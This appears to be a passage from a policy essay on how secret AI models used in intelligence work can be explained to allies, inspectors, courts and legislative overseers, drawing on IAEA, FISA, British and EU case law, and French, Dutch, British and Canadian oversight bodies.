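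Carnegie and Carson also identify two drawbacks. The arrangement conflicts with the openness that people expect of international organizations, and it gives leverage to the states that hold the intelligence. A model could increase that leverage. If it flagged 109 sites in several countries and its owner told inspectors only about the 30 in a rival's territory, the inspectors would find violations only there, even if every tip was honest.

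The accused country will ask to see the evidence. After Powell's speech, Iraq's ambassador complained that Powell had spoken for 90 minutes while Iraq got seven to reply, which was too short to refute all the allegations (Aldouri 2003). Iran had a stronger complaint. In 2005 the United States began showing the IAEA a set of documents, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that described work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead. Iran said they were forgeries and asked for copies. In May 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, repeatedly urged the suppliers of the documents to let Iran have copies.

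Iran couldn't properly rebut documents it could not examine, but the suppliers had reason to fear that a complete copy would show Iran which office the documents came from, and perhaps who had taken them. The IAEA dealt with this partly by comparing the documents with information from more than ten countries and with its own findings. In 2011 it called the material credible overall, and in 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. By then a decade had passed since the first briefing, and Iran still rejected the documents.

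A later case went better because the inspectors obtained their own evidence. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister said publicly that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. Iran then had to explain the particles even if it rejected Israel's intelligence, and the IAEA did not find its explanations credible. The site was among those that led the IAEA board to decide in June 2025 that Iran had breached its obligations.

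So an inspectorate may need only an address from the fuel-plant model, as long as its own visit can settle the question. It also needs to know how often the model's flags are right. At the 8 per cent rate worked out earlier, 11 out of 12 visits would find no fuel plant, and the countries concerned would soon stop cooperating. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms-control agreements but warns of risks to both the supplier and the inspectorate. The inspectorate may, for example, look like the supplier's agent. Powell reported that Iraq's vice president had accused the UN inspectors of spying.

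### When allies share the AI system

Allies are starting to use the same AI systems, though public information about them is scarce. The largest known example is the Maven Smart System, which NATO's procurement agency bought from the American company Palantir in March 2025. The system grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by looking for objects in drone video. NATO said its version would help staff at Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations, combine intelligence, choose targets and plan.

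Staff at the headquarters evidently receive the system's outputs. In its announcement, NATO didn't say what explanations come with them, whether the 32 member countries can test the models, or whether any member can see the training data. Nothing public from 2026 seems to answer these questions. A company owns the software, so trade secrets may also limit what members can learn. The third-party rule applies to the intelligence members feed in, so an output that combines reports from ten countries could need the consent of all ten before NATO showed it to an eleventh.

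AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone further towards sharing the model itself. In December 2023 the three governments announced that they would use common AI algorithms on their maritime patrol aircraft to process data from one another's sonobuoys, floating sensors that detect submarines by sound. Sharing these algorithms is easier because all three countries have similar aircraft and sensors, so the algorithms reveal few methods that the others don't already use. A model trained on one country's intercepts would be much harder to share, since its users might be able to extract some of the training data.

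A partner that can't have the model can still test it. Suppose the partner knows which ten of 20 buildings are fuel plants and asks the agency which ones its model flags. If the model classifies at least 18 correctly, the partner can be fairly sure it isn't guessing, because coin tosses would do as well only about once in 5,000 tries. This wouldn't show what share of the model's flags are right across a whole region, where plants are much rarer, but it checks the model directly and needs no explanation.

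The test can expose sensitive information from both sides. By sending the list, the partner reveals which buildings it has been investigating. It could hide the 20 among 500 other addresses, but the agency would then need heat, traffic and purchase readings for all 520. If the agency couldn't score a building, the partner would learn of a gap in American collection.

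## What can courts be told?

A flag that one country passes to another can end up in court, where a judge will want to know the reasons for it. Spain refused to admit two Algerians because Germany had entered alerts about them in a database that European border authorities share. The alerts gave no reasons. Both Algerians were married to Spanish citizens, which entitled them to enter unless they posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain had broken the law by acting on the alerts alone. According to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), Germany should have supplied further information and Spain should have considered it.

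Officials entered those alerts, but a model's unexplained flag has the same weakness. No court seems to have ordered an intelligence agency to explain a model's flag in a public case, so the evidence comes from older disputes about secret evidence and from civilian algorithms.

### Who sees what

Suppose the government prosecutes the owner of the suspected fuel plant. In American criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs classified evidence. If the defence is entitled to a classified document, prosecutors can privately ask the judge to let them delete parts of it. They can also offer a summary, or a written admission of the facts the document would help to prove. If the defence wants to use classified material at trial, the judge must accept a substitute that gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

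The defence must first show that the secret material would help its case, and agencies closely guard even dull material. In *United States v. Yunis* (1989), a hijacking case, an appeals court explained that the contents of the intercepted conversations were less sensitive than the fact that the government could intercept them.

A substitute could work well for a model's track record. If the government admits that only 8 per cent of the model's flags are right, the owner's lawyer can attack its reliability without seeing the model's weights. A substitute would work badly for the traffic reading. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a taxi firm renting the roof for its radio mast, but the owner won't think to mention it unless he knows that communications counted against him. The flag may also never come up in court. If prosecutors can prove their case with invoices and a search of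 the building, the judge may decide that the original tip has no bearing on guilt, and if investigators used parallel construction, the defence may not know there was a tip.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 gives the defence even less. It lets a specialist court authorize surveillance of suspected agents of foreign powers. If prosecutors use the results in an ordinary trial, they must notify the defendant, who can ask the trial judge to exclude them. But once the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the surveillance application alone. She may show parts of it to the defence only if she can't otherwise decide accurately whether the surveillance was lawful. In 2014 a judge in Chicago ordered prosecutors to show an application to defence lawyers with clearances, apparently the first such order, and an appeals court reversed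 it within months. One of the appeal judges agreed with the result but pointed out that defendants can normally challenge a warrant by proving that the application contained false statements, a challenge that is almost impossible for someone who can't read the application.

Private review lets the agency give the judge a complete explanation without alerting the target, but no one present has an interest in finding faults in that explanation. If only 8 per cent of the people a model flagged as foreign agents were in fact foreign agents, a flag alone would probably fall well short of probable cause, the standard the judge has to apply, but she would have to know to ask for that figure.

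In civil suits, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from the case altogether. The Supreme Court set out the rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash sought the Air Force's accident report. The head of the department must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege. The judge then decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security, preferably without reading the evidence. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without looking at the report. When it became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment on board and a good deal about maintenance mistakes.

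If the secret is central to the dispute, the judge may dismiss the whole case. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that FISA's private review does not displace the state secrets privilege. An owner who sued over a mistaken flag might therefore get no explanation, even if the agency could write a harmless one.

British courts can consider secret evidence in closed hearings, from which they exclude the person concerned and his own lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate attends instead. The special advocate can test the evidence and argue for more disclosure, but may take instructions from the person only before seeing any secret material, as the judge Sir Anthony Clarke explained in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009). After that, the advocate needs the court's permission for any contact with the person.

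| Procedure | What the judge sees | What the lawyers see | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified Information Procedures Act | The original and the proposed substitute | The substitute, and sometimes the original if they have clearance | The substitute |
| FISA review | The surveillance application and order | Normally nothing secret | Notice that prosecutors will use the results |
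| State secrets privilege | The government's claim, and sometimes the evidence | Nothing secret | Nothing secret |
| British closed hearing | The open and secret evidence | The special advocate sees both, the person's own lawyers only the open part | The open part |

### The gist

The main British case on how much the person must be told is *AF (No 3)*, decided in 2009 by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. It concerned control orders, which restricted the lives of terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. The government had told one of the men, known as AE, that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities. He could do little except deny it, but a judge had upheld his order after a closed hearing with a special advocate.

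Shortly before the Lords heard the appeal, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled on the detention of other terrorism suspects in *A v United Kingdom*. It held that a special advocate can't usefully do the job unless the suspect knows enough about the allegations to give instructions. The court gave the example of a suspect accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can offer an alibi without learning who reported him. A hearing is unfair if the suspect hears only general assertions and the decision rests "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material. The Lords applied this rule to control orders, however strong the secret evidence might be.

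The judges disagreed about whether the rule made decisions more accurate. In the court below, Lord Justice Sedley had argued that nobody can know what difference disclosure would make until the other side has answered. He wrote that many lawyers had seen apparently solid evidence collapse after ten minutes of well-informed questioning. Lord Hoffmann replied that such reversals are rare. He followed the European ruling only because Britain was bound by it, and feared it might destroy the system of control orders. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, partly agreed with him and thought judges could have managed without the rule at little risk of injustice. But he saw good reasons for it. The government needed only reasonable suspicion, which can come from misreading innocent facts, and secret accusations prevent families and the public from seeing that the court has been fair.

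His point about innocent facts applies to the fuel plant. A special advocate could raise the possibility of a glassworks, but she couldn't know about the taxi firm's mast unless the owner told her.

If the government froze the owner's assets and had to give him the gist of its case, it might consider these versions:

| What the owner is told | Can he answer it? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
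| "An AI model assessed that your building is a fuel plant." | He can only deny it | That he is under suspicion |
| "Heat contributed 0.45, traffic 0.24 and purchases 0.06." | Hardly, since it contains no dates or actions | The interception, and much of the model's rule |
| "Your building ran unusually hot in May, and you bought materials used to make fuel in April." | Yes, with furnace logs and invoices | Roughly when the agency was looking, and that it has purchase records |
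| "Communications around your building resemble those at known fuel plants." | Only if he can think of an innocent cause | The interception |

The complete feature attribution in the second row gives away the most and helps him very little, because it describes the model's calculation, not what he allegedly did. The third row is a reasonable gist of the heat and purchases. The fourth is harder to improve because the allegation itself reveals the source, which the rule lets the government hide. A resemblance also has no date or place he could offer an alibi for, so a model that works by resemblance may leave the government with nothing specific to disclose.

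An explanation could help the judge decide whether secret material was decisive. Traffic supplied only 32 per cent of the score, but removing it would clear the flag. The judge would still have to consider all the other evidence, because she is reviewing the government's whole case, not only the model's output. But she could learn more about the flag from a reliable counterfactual than from an official's recollection of what mattered.

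British courts don't require a gist in every case. In 2010 the Court of Appeal required one for financial restrictions on an Iranian bank, which suggests that the rule would cover the owner's assets. But in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to extend the rule to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and claimed discrimination. Because less was at stake than a person's liberty, he could lose his claim without learning the gist of the secret case.

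### At least one good reason

*Kadi II* (2013) is the leading EU case on asset freezes. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had been on a United Nations list of people linked to al-Qaeda since 2001, and the EU had frozen his funds. After he won his first case, the EU sent him the UN committee's summary of reasons and kept the freeze. The Court of Justice ruled that the authorities must disclose at least this summary, and that at least one of the reasons must be specific, supported by evidence and sufficient on its own to justify the freeze.

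Most of the reasons were specific enough, but the court rejected as too vague an allegation that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The summary didn't include the names of the firms or the extremists, or the dates of the alleged conduct. No evidence supported the other reasons, so Kadi won again.

Under EU law, the authorities may keep evidence from the person concerned for security reasons, but the court must be able to examine it and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If the authorities refuse to show it to the court, the judges can rely only on what the person has seen, and the authorities will probably lose. In the United States, an official who successfully claims the state secrets privilege may end the case.

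The test is awkward for models that add up weak signals. For the fuel plant, the heat is a specific reason and the thermal image supports it, but it contributes only 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.6. No reason would be sufficient on its own, even if the model were usually right. The problem would be worse with 500 inputs that each contributed a little. A court might treat the combination as one reason, but the owner would then need to know about all its important parts.

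American courts have asked for less in cases about the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft. At first, people who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled this unconstitutional and said the government must give the plaintiffs notice and, where security allowed, an unclassified summary of its reasons. The government's new procedure promised such summaries to US citizens and permanent residents where possible. A federal appeals court approved it in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), although the summaries omitted some reasons and the government hadn't disclosed all its evidence.

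A sanitized explanation could meet this standard fairly easily. The third version in the table probably would, since the government could leave out the traffic on security grounds. But a summary that leaves out too much can still be unlawful. In a 2012 case about the frozen assets of an Islamic charity, another panel of the same appeals court found that the Treasury had told the charity only one of its three reasons, and that it should at least have considered using an unclassified summary or a lawyer with clearance. The charity gained little from the ruling, because the judges decided that fuller disclosure would not have changed the outcome. In *AF (No 3)*, the British judges had refused to treat that argument as decisive.

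### When an algorithm gives the reason

*Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres* (2022), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, is the most direct ruling on opaque models in security work. A European directive requires airlines to give passengers' booking data to national authorities, which compare it with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that it may be impossible to work out why such a system flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

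The scope of the ban is uncertain. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, calls the passage "rather ambiguous" and thinks it perhaps allows machine learning under very strict conditions. The fuel-plant model would be allowed, because its three weights are fixed and anyone can read them. A large neural network that stopped learning before the agency began to use it would also have fixed weights, so the wording of the ban might not cover it, but the court's reason for the ban would still apply because nobody could explain why the network flagged a passenger.

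The court also set out who must be able to understand a flag. The authorities don't have to give the passenger the criteria at the outset, but they must make sure he understands the program well enough to decide whether to go to court. The reviewing judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. Biltgen notes that in principle the passenger must have the same opportunity, although the judgment makes an exception for threats to state security. Staff must also review each flag individually before anyone acts on it, and their conclusion takes priority over the program's. This review matters because about five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

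EU law generally leaves national security to the member states, so these rules do not cover everything an intelligence agency does. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice ruled that EU law applies when governments make telecoms companies analyze customer data for security purposes. The court required specific and reliable criteria, binding review by a court or an independent body, and a human check before any action against a person.

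Trade secrets can obstruct an explanation as effectively as state secrets, and the EU Court of Justice addressed them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, but cited trade secrecy when she asked how it had calculated her score. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation had to enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

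She was not entitled to the whole algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been a proper explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believed that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interests against the company's. Austria could not replace that weighing with a general rule excluding trade secrets.

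An agency couldn't safely give the plant's owner the same kind of counterfactual, because he would learn from it how much heat to hide. But it could adapt the court's solution for trade secrets by giving the full explanation to a judge, who could test whether each detail needed protection before deciding what the owner may see. The right to an explanation comes from the EU's data protection regulation, which doesn't cover national security, so a government would have to adopt this arrangement by choice or under another law.

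American courts have been less consistent about trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that he couldn't check the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial program that had rated him a high risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld his sentence but required future presentence reports to warn judges about the program's limits. At oral argument, the judges had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. One judge wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of the program was "a significant problem", according to *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019).

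Other courts have decided that an agency that can't explain a program must accept limits on using it. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston considered a case about a school district that used a company's secret formula to rate teachers, who could lose their jobs as a result. He thought the proper remedy for an unfair policy of this kind was to end the policy and let the company keep its formula secret. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the manufacturer of a facial recognition system had refused to reveal its training data. The English Court of Appeal understood the commercial reasons but held that they didn't excuse the police from checking the system for bias. An intelligence agency that buys a commercial model may likewise be unable to explain a flag, even to a judge with full clearance, because of the supplier's secrecy.

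The New Jersey case *State v. Arteaga* (2023) is closer to the fuel plant example because the program provided only a lead. Facial recognition suggested a robbery suspect, and witnesses then picked him out of photographs. The appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the search, including the program's error rates and the other candidates it had found. The judges accepted that the defendant needed this to challenge the identification and to argue that someone else was responsible. If the same reasoning applied to intelligence models, prosecutors couldn't always avoid questions about a flag by relying only on evidence they found afterwards.

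### Dropping the case

A government that loses an argument over disclosure can still keep its secret by dropping the case. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for images of child abuse, ran it for about two weeks, and used malware to find visitors' IP addresses. Those charged included Jay Michaud, a school district employee in Washington state. His lawyers asked for the full code, including the part that had broken into his computer, so that an expert could check whether the software had done only what the FBI claimed.

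The judge in *United States v. Michaud* agreed that the defence needed the code, but he accepted that the government had good reason to keep it secret. He excluded the evidence the code had produced rather than force the FBI to hand the code over. In March 2017 prosecutors dropped the charges. They told the court that they had to choose between disclosing classified information and dismissing the case, and they reserved the right to charge Michaud again if disclosure became possible.

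The FBI had used the same software against many other visitors to the site, and judges in other Playpen cases refused similar requests. Dropping one prosecution therefore protected the technique and the remaining cases. An agency with a valuable model would face the same choice. If the model supported 100 prosecutions, a full explanation in one of them could help targets in the other 99, so the agency might abandon even a strong case. Courts would then tend to see the model only in cases where no judge had agreed to examine how it works.

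The FBI sometimes planned for the risk of disclosure in court. Its 2012 agreement with the sheriff of Erie County, New York, covered devices that imitate phone masts to locate mobile phones. If the FBI asked, the sheriff had to seek the dismissal of a case rather than disclose information about the devices. An agency that lends a model to the police could ask for a similar promise.

The same thing happens outside criminal law. After *AF (No 3)*, the British government ended the control orders on AF and AE rather than disclose more of its case. In the United States, Yonas Fikre sued over his place on the No Fly List, and the government removed him from it while the case was pending, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same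 reasons. But the ruling didn't require the government to tell him those reasons.

### Will judges demand explanations?

Deeks argues that judges will help create the demand for explainable AI. As they decide one dispute after another, they will work out which explanations are useful to whom. Officials who expect to be sued will then buy or build systems that can provide those explanations. She mainly discusses government regulation and criminal sentencing, but also expects cases about frozen assets and about surveillance orders based on predictions of who is a foreign agent.

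She distinguishes explanations of a whole model from explanations of one result. A judge may want the model explained, to find out whether it generally works, while the person affected needs an explanation of the result. This distinction suits secret cases because the two explanations can go to different readers. The judge could study the test results and training data in private, and the owner of the fuel plant could receive the gist about heat and purchases.

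She also suggests that courts could protect trade secrets by using a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the original. But an agency could use a surrogate to make an unfair model look fair, which is called fairwashing, so someone would have to compare the surrogate with the original before a judge relied on it.

The usual objection is that judges defer to the government on national security and won't ask hard questions about its models. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court called the decision to grant a security clearance a "predictive judgment" to be made by officials with the necessary expertise. Government lawyers could describe a model's flag similarly. Deeks herself notes that courts give agencies particular deference on technical predictions within their expertise. Some scholars she discusses think an agency need only show that its algorithm worked as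 intended and served a justified purpose.

Judges don't always defer to the government when it gives them only conclusions. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the government relied on intelligence reports to justify holding a man at Guantánamo Bay. The reports repeatedly described events as having "reportedly" happened, but didn't identify who had reported them or give any reason to believe the claims. The appeals court ruled that it couldn't assess the reliability of such claims, and that repeating them didn't make them true. An AI system's score of 0.75, presented without test results, would be open to the same objection, even if three agencies quoted it.

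Three years later, in another Guantánamo case, the same court told judges to presume that an official intelligence report accurately records what a source said. They did not have to presume that the source had told the truth. For the fuel plant, judges would presume that the model had produced a score of 0.75, but not that the building made fuel. The government would still have to show why the court should believe the score.

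A greater obstacle to Deeks's prediction may be the shortage of cases. Most people will never learn that a model flagged them, and some who do will find that the state secrets privilege blocks their claim. When a court does rule, other judges may be unable to build on its reasoning because the judgment is secret. In one of the control-order cases that reached the Court of Appeal alongside AF's, the trial judge had issued only a secret judgment. If a judge set out in such a judgment what a good explanation of a model requires, defence lawyers couldn't cite the judgment and developers couldn't design models to meet its requirements.

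The move to commercial models might make judges less deferential. Deeks suggests that a court could give less weight to an agency's prediction if it came from a black box the agency had bought, since the prediction would rest on the company's expertise rather than the agency's. American intelligence agencies now have orders to buy commercial models quickly. To keep that deference, an agency would have to test each model itself and be ready to explain the results to a judge.

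## Can cleared overseers judge a secret model?

Courts examine a model only if a case brings it before them. Legislative committees, inspectors general and commissioners don't have to wait for a lawsuit, and the law lets many of them see almost anything an agency holds. But they may still be unable to judge a model they have full access to. An inspector who opened the file on the fuel-plant model would find three weights and a threshold, and she could check any flag with a calculator. If the agency later replaced the model with a neural network, she might get a file of several billion numbers, and she couldn't tell from them why the network had flagged a building, even though the agency had hidden nothing from her.

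### The double black box

Deeks's "double black box" is this inspector's problem across a whole government. Her Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, which introduced her 2025 book, argues that overseers of secret work already find it hard to tell whether officials acted lawfully and sensibly, who was to blame for a mistake, and how officials justify what they did. Opaque models add a second obstacle to each task. A committee that doubts an air strike must now also judge the quality of the prediction behind it. If the strike hit a glassworks, the fault might lie with the commander, the analyst, the developers or the people who labelled the training data. Officials already kept their reasons secret, and when they rely on an opaque model, they may not fully know those reasons themselves.

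She thinks secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among competent, honest officials, because fewer people with different views get to question them.

Her main remedy is a law on high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the covert-action statute, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees. If Congress can't agree on such a law, she wants it at least to demand reports on how agencies use AI. Congress could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. Inside the executive branch, lawyers would help decide whether to use a model, and several departments would review high-risk tools together, as the Obama and Biden administrations did for targeted killings. She also looks to foreign allies, state governments and technology companies, which have some leverage because they see some of what the agencies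 do and the agencies need their help. She doesn't claim that any one of these checks would be enough.

Much depends on what counts as high-risk, and the law would have to classify uses as well as models. The fuel-plant model looks fairly harmless while it only helps an analyst choose which images to study. If a commander starts using its flags to plan air strikes, it becomes much riskier, even though the software is the same.

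### What critics doubt

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) accepts the diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. A covert operation is a distinct event that the president can report, while a model may run in the background all day. If the fuel-plant model raises 200 flags a day, no committee will want 200 notices, so Congress would have to decide which decisions or incidents an agency must report. Patel also asks what the committees would need to see. They could request training data, outputs, case studies or simulations, but she questions whether members and staff have the expertise to evaluate any of these.

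The quality of a report also depends on the person or software that writes it. TechRadar's *"Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can"* describes Pentagon officials boasting that they use the department's AI platform to produce reports for Congress. Staff are supposed to review the text before they submit it. If they review it carelessly, a committee could receive one model's account of another model's decision, and both models' accounts could be unfaithful.

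More paperwork may not help. Just Security's 2021 article *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* says the agencies already give Congress hundreds of reports, briefings and hearings a year. The two intelligence committees and the two defence appropriations subcommittees, which provide the money, do most of the oversight. They often measure a program by its cost and schedule, which suits a satellite better than a model that developers keep revising. The article recommends that they act more like a company's board, which leaves daily details to managers and concentrates on strategy and risk.

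This is nearly the opposite of what Deeks wants, and it requires a good deal of trust. A company's board can trust its managers partly because independent auditors check the accounts. Without a similar check, a committee that stepped back from the details might not learn that it had been misinformed.

Patel is most sceptical about companies as a check, because they are pressing the government to adopt AI and warning it against regulation. She would rather strengthen the agencies' own privacy and civil-liberties offices, which have historically lacked access and resources, and would have Congress set minimum staffing levels for them. She also notes that the agencies' chief AI officers have to both promote AI and police it.

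NSM-25, the Biden memorandum, required annual inventories of high-impact AI systems and annual reports from the officials who oversaw them. Patel proposed publishing unclassified versions of the inventories and as much of the reports as possible. Eleven months after her review appeared, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, so her proposal now depends on new guidance or an act of Congress.

Deeks and Patel also disagree about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court). Deeks expects it to ask about a model's training data, parameters and error rates if the government relies on the model to justify surveillance. Patel isn't sure it would ask unless Congress required the information. The court's own files include a good test case of judges relying on an agency's description of its software.

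### What the NSA could not explain in 2009

From May 2006 the FISA court let the NSA collect telephone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, and most concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything. As a condition, the court let the NSA search them only with a phone number for which it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist group.

The NSA also had an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with the incoming records and reported any matches. In August 2006 the NSA told the court that every foreign number on the list had met the standard of suspicion, and it made similar statements in every later report until December 2008. But when the government counted in January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or about 11 per cent, had met the standard.

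The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's declassified *Order* (2009), dated March 2, describes how the error survived. An NSA lawyer had drafted the first report and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but people who knew the program failed to correct it. The NSA said its technical staff and lawyers had unknowingly used the same terms with different meanings. Some staff apparently believed the court's restrictions covered only "archived" data and not records that had just arrived, a reading the judge said "strains credulity".

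The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, added in a sworn declaration that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture. He was describing August 2006, and said only that this had probably contributed to the false reports. The judge concluded that this lack of understanding had evidently lasted until February 2009, when the NSA discovered that another of its tools had been searching the records improperly since the program began.

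Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts who didn't know which records they were searching used 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA gave them more training and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Even so, one analyst didn't install the new version, and two others later used 280 unchecked numbers. The judge found that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was following the rules.

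The software in this case was far simpler than a modern model. The complete explanation for each alert was that a number in the new records was also on the list. Yet employees could understand their own parts of the system and still be wrong about the whole. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), filed that August, found no single cause and blamed the system's complexity, a lack of shared understanding, and too much attention to what analysts could do with the data. To find out how its own system worked, the NSA had technical, legal and operational experts diagram the entire flow of data and examine each component. Experts could do the same for the equipment around a neural network, but they couldn't diagram the workings of the network itself.

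The case supports Deeks's argument about secrecy, since no outsider could compare the NSA's description with the facts. It supports her argument about opaque software less strongly, because a judge could have caught the error without understanding the system. If the list had the same mix of numbers in earlier years, a judge who picked one at random and asked for the paperwork would have had an 89 per cent chance of finding that it hadn't met the standard. If the judge had checked two, the chance of finding at least one that hadn't met the standard would have been almost 99 per cent.

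An overseer could use this method on a modern model. If the agency says an analyst reviews every flag before anyone acts on it, the overseer can choose ten flags and ask to see the reviews. This would test whether the agency keeps its promises. Finding out whether the model is any good requires the testing by a cleared outsider described earlier.

The judge could also restrict the system without understanding it. He barred the NSA from searching the records without the court's approval in each case, except to prevent an imminent threat to life, until the government could restore his confidence. But he let the collection continue because officials insisted it was vital. The court had learned of the violations only because the government reported them, more than two and a half years after they began.

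### Inspectors in four countries

French law lets the intelligence services run software that scans communications data for signs of a threat, under the supervision of an independent commission, the CNCTR. According to *La CNCTR: dix ans de contrôle*, the commission's tenth-anniversary volume, the software searches anonymized data for patterns its designers fixed in advance. When it finds a match, the service must make a separate request to identify the person. The commission gives its opinion on the software's design, any later change, the detection criteria and each request to identify someone.

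The prime minister authorizes each algorithm after receiving that opinion, legislators heard in an Assemblée nationale committee debate. If he wants to overrule the commission, France's highest administrative court normally has to decide before the service can go ahead. According to another Assemblée nationale document, the data goes to an office under the prime minister, and the commission considers this an essential safeguard because the services can't access the data directly.

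Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) reported in June that six algorithms were in service. That is few enough for inspectors to examine each one closely, and criteria that a designer fixed in advance are much easier to read than a neural network's weights. But the count covers only this legal technique, so the services may use other models for other work.

Algorithms are also a small part of the commission's workload. Its nine members, four of them legislators, and 22 staff handled roughly 100,000 requests for all kinds of surveillance in 2025, or about 400 every working day. Its president, Vincent Mazauric, has quoted a journalist who compared the commission to a neighbourhood policeman parachuted into the middle of a motorway interchange. The commission objected to 447 of the 2025 requests, or 0.4 per cent, compared with 803 the year before. The services may have learned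 what the commission will accept, or the commission may have become less strict.

The commission sometimes depends on the services for its tools. Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* (2026) reported that the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, had equipped it to monitor international surveillance, including the DGSE's own. This may be the only practical way to inspect a secret system, but an inspector using the service's tool will find only what the tool can show. The commission has also had to ask for central storage of the data that services take from hacked computers and phones. Intelligence Online's *French wiretap watchdog keeps close eye on services' 'hacking'* (2026) says the project should be finished by the end of 2027. Meanwhile, the use of such hacking more than doubled in five years, according to the CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025).

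French legislators also want to see more of the algorithms. In *Amendement N° CL25*, Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues persuaded a committee to require that parliament's intelligence delegation receive reports with examples of how the services use algorithms. Their explanatory note refers to a copy of the algorithms, but the adopted text requires only examples. A legislator who received a copy could test it, or at least ask an expert to. She would learn much less from examples chosen by the government, for the same reason that a customer should be wary of a single counterfactual.

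The Dutch, British and Canadian bodies have different powers:

| Body | What it may inspect | What it can do | Technical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: CNCTR | The design, criteria and alerts of each algorithm | Object, and a court must normally decide if the prime minister wants to go ahead anyway | One member with expertise in communications, and some tools from the DGSE |
| Netherlands: CTIVD | The two services' files and systems | Stop some operations under a temporary law of 2024 | Its own technical staff |
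| Britain: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Documents and systems | Refuse warrants through judicial commissioners, and inspect afterwards | A panel of outside technology experts |
| Canada: NSIRA | Any information except cabinet secrets | Review and recommend | Its own technology team |

The CTIVD's power to stop operations applies mainly to investigations of countries that carry out cyberattacks. Britain's Technology Advisory Panel advises the commissioner and ministers on how new technology affects surveillance and privacy, so it can explain to a judge what a model does, though it doesn't approve warrants.

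Expert advice is of limited use if the agency doesn't disclose the problem. In 2019 the British commissioner learned that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years kept intercepted data on systems without being sure it could delete the data on time. Judges had approved warrants after receiving assurances that MI5 handled such data properly. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully. As in the American case, the overseers had a right to the information but didn't know what to ask for.

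A second Canadian body, the Intelligence Commissioner, offers a useful approach to this problem. The commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain activities before they begin, based on whether the minister's reasons for authorizing them are reasonable. According to the Bureau du commissaire au renseignement's *Le Rapport annuel 2025 du commissaire au renseignement est déposé au Parlement* (2026), he made a record 14 decisions in 2025. In one, he refused to approve a new class of otherwise illegal acts because the minister hadn't explained how some of them would comply with the law, or hadn't considered their effects on institutions such as universities and the press. The commissioner didn't have to prove that the acts would be unlawful.

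An overseer of AI could apply the same rule. The agency would have to explain why the fuel-plant model was fit for the task before using it, so she would not have to show that the model was biased or inaccurate. An official could still write persuasive reasons for a bad model, so the overseer would need someone with technical knowledge to test those reasons.

### Who checks the American agencies?

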